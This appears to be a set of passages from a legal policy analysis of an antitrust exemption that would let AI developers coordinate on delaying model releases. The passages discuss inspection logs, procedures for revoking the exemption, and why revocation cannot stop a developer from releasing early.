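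The log would work best if each entry named the people involved and a system outside the developers' control timestamped it. Inspectors could ask about any contact that appears in Google's log but not in OpenAI's. These checks are much easier for a delayed release than for a delay in training, because inspectors would need detailed records of computing use to tell whether a company was still training a model.

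Protection could end automatically for breaches that take no judgement to identify, such as continuing past the end date. If the developers sincerely disagree with officials about whether the danger remains, the agency should give them notice and a few days to reply. The statute should let the agency decide based on the facts named in the approval, without repeating its full market analysis. This would give the developers weaker safeguards against a hasty decision, but a long procedure would outlast the agreed delay. In the Delta case, the court suspended the order for nine months while it considered the airlines' challenge, long enough for four 60-day delays.

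But the threat of revocation cannot make a developer keep its promise to wait. Suppose one of the four releases its model on day 20. It has broken the agreement, but customers get the product sooner and the developer no longer needs immunity for holding it back. Its rivals might release their own models in response, and revoking the certificate would not restore the delay. If Congress wanted the delay to be binding, it would have to add a separate penalty for early release or let the other parties enforce the agreement in court.
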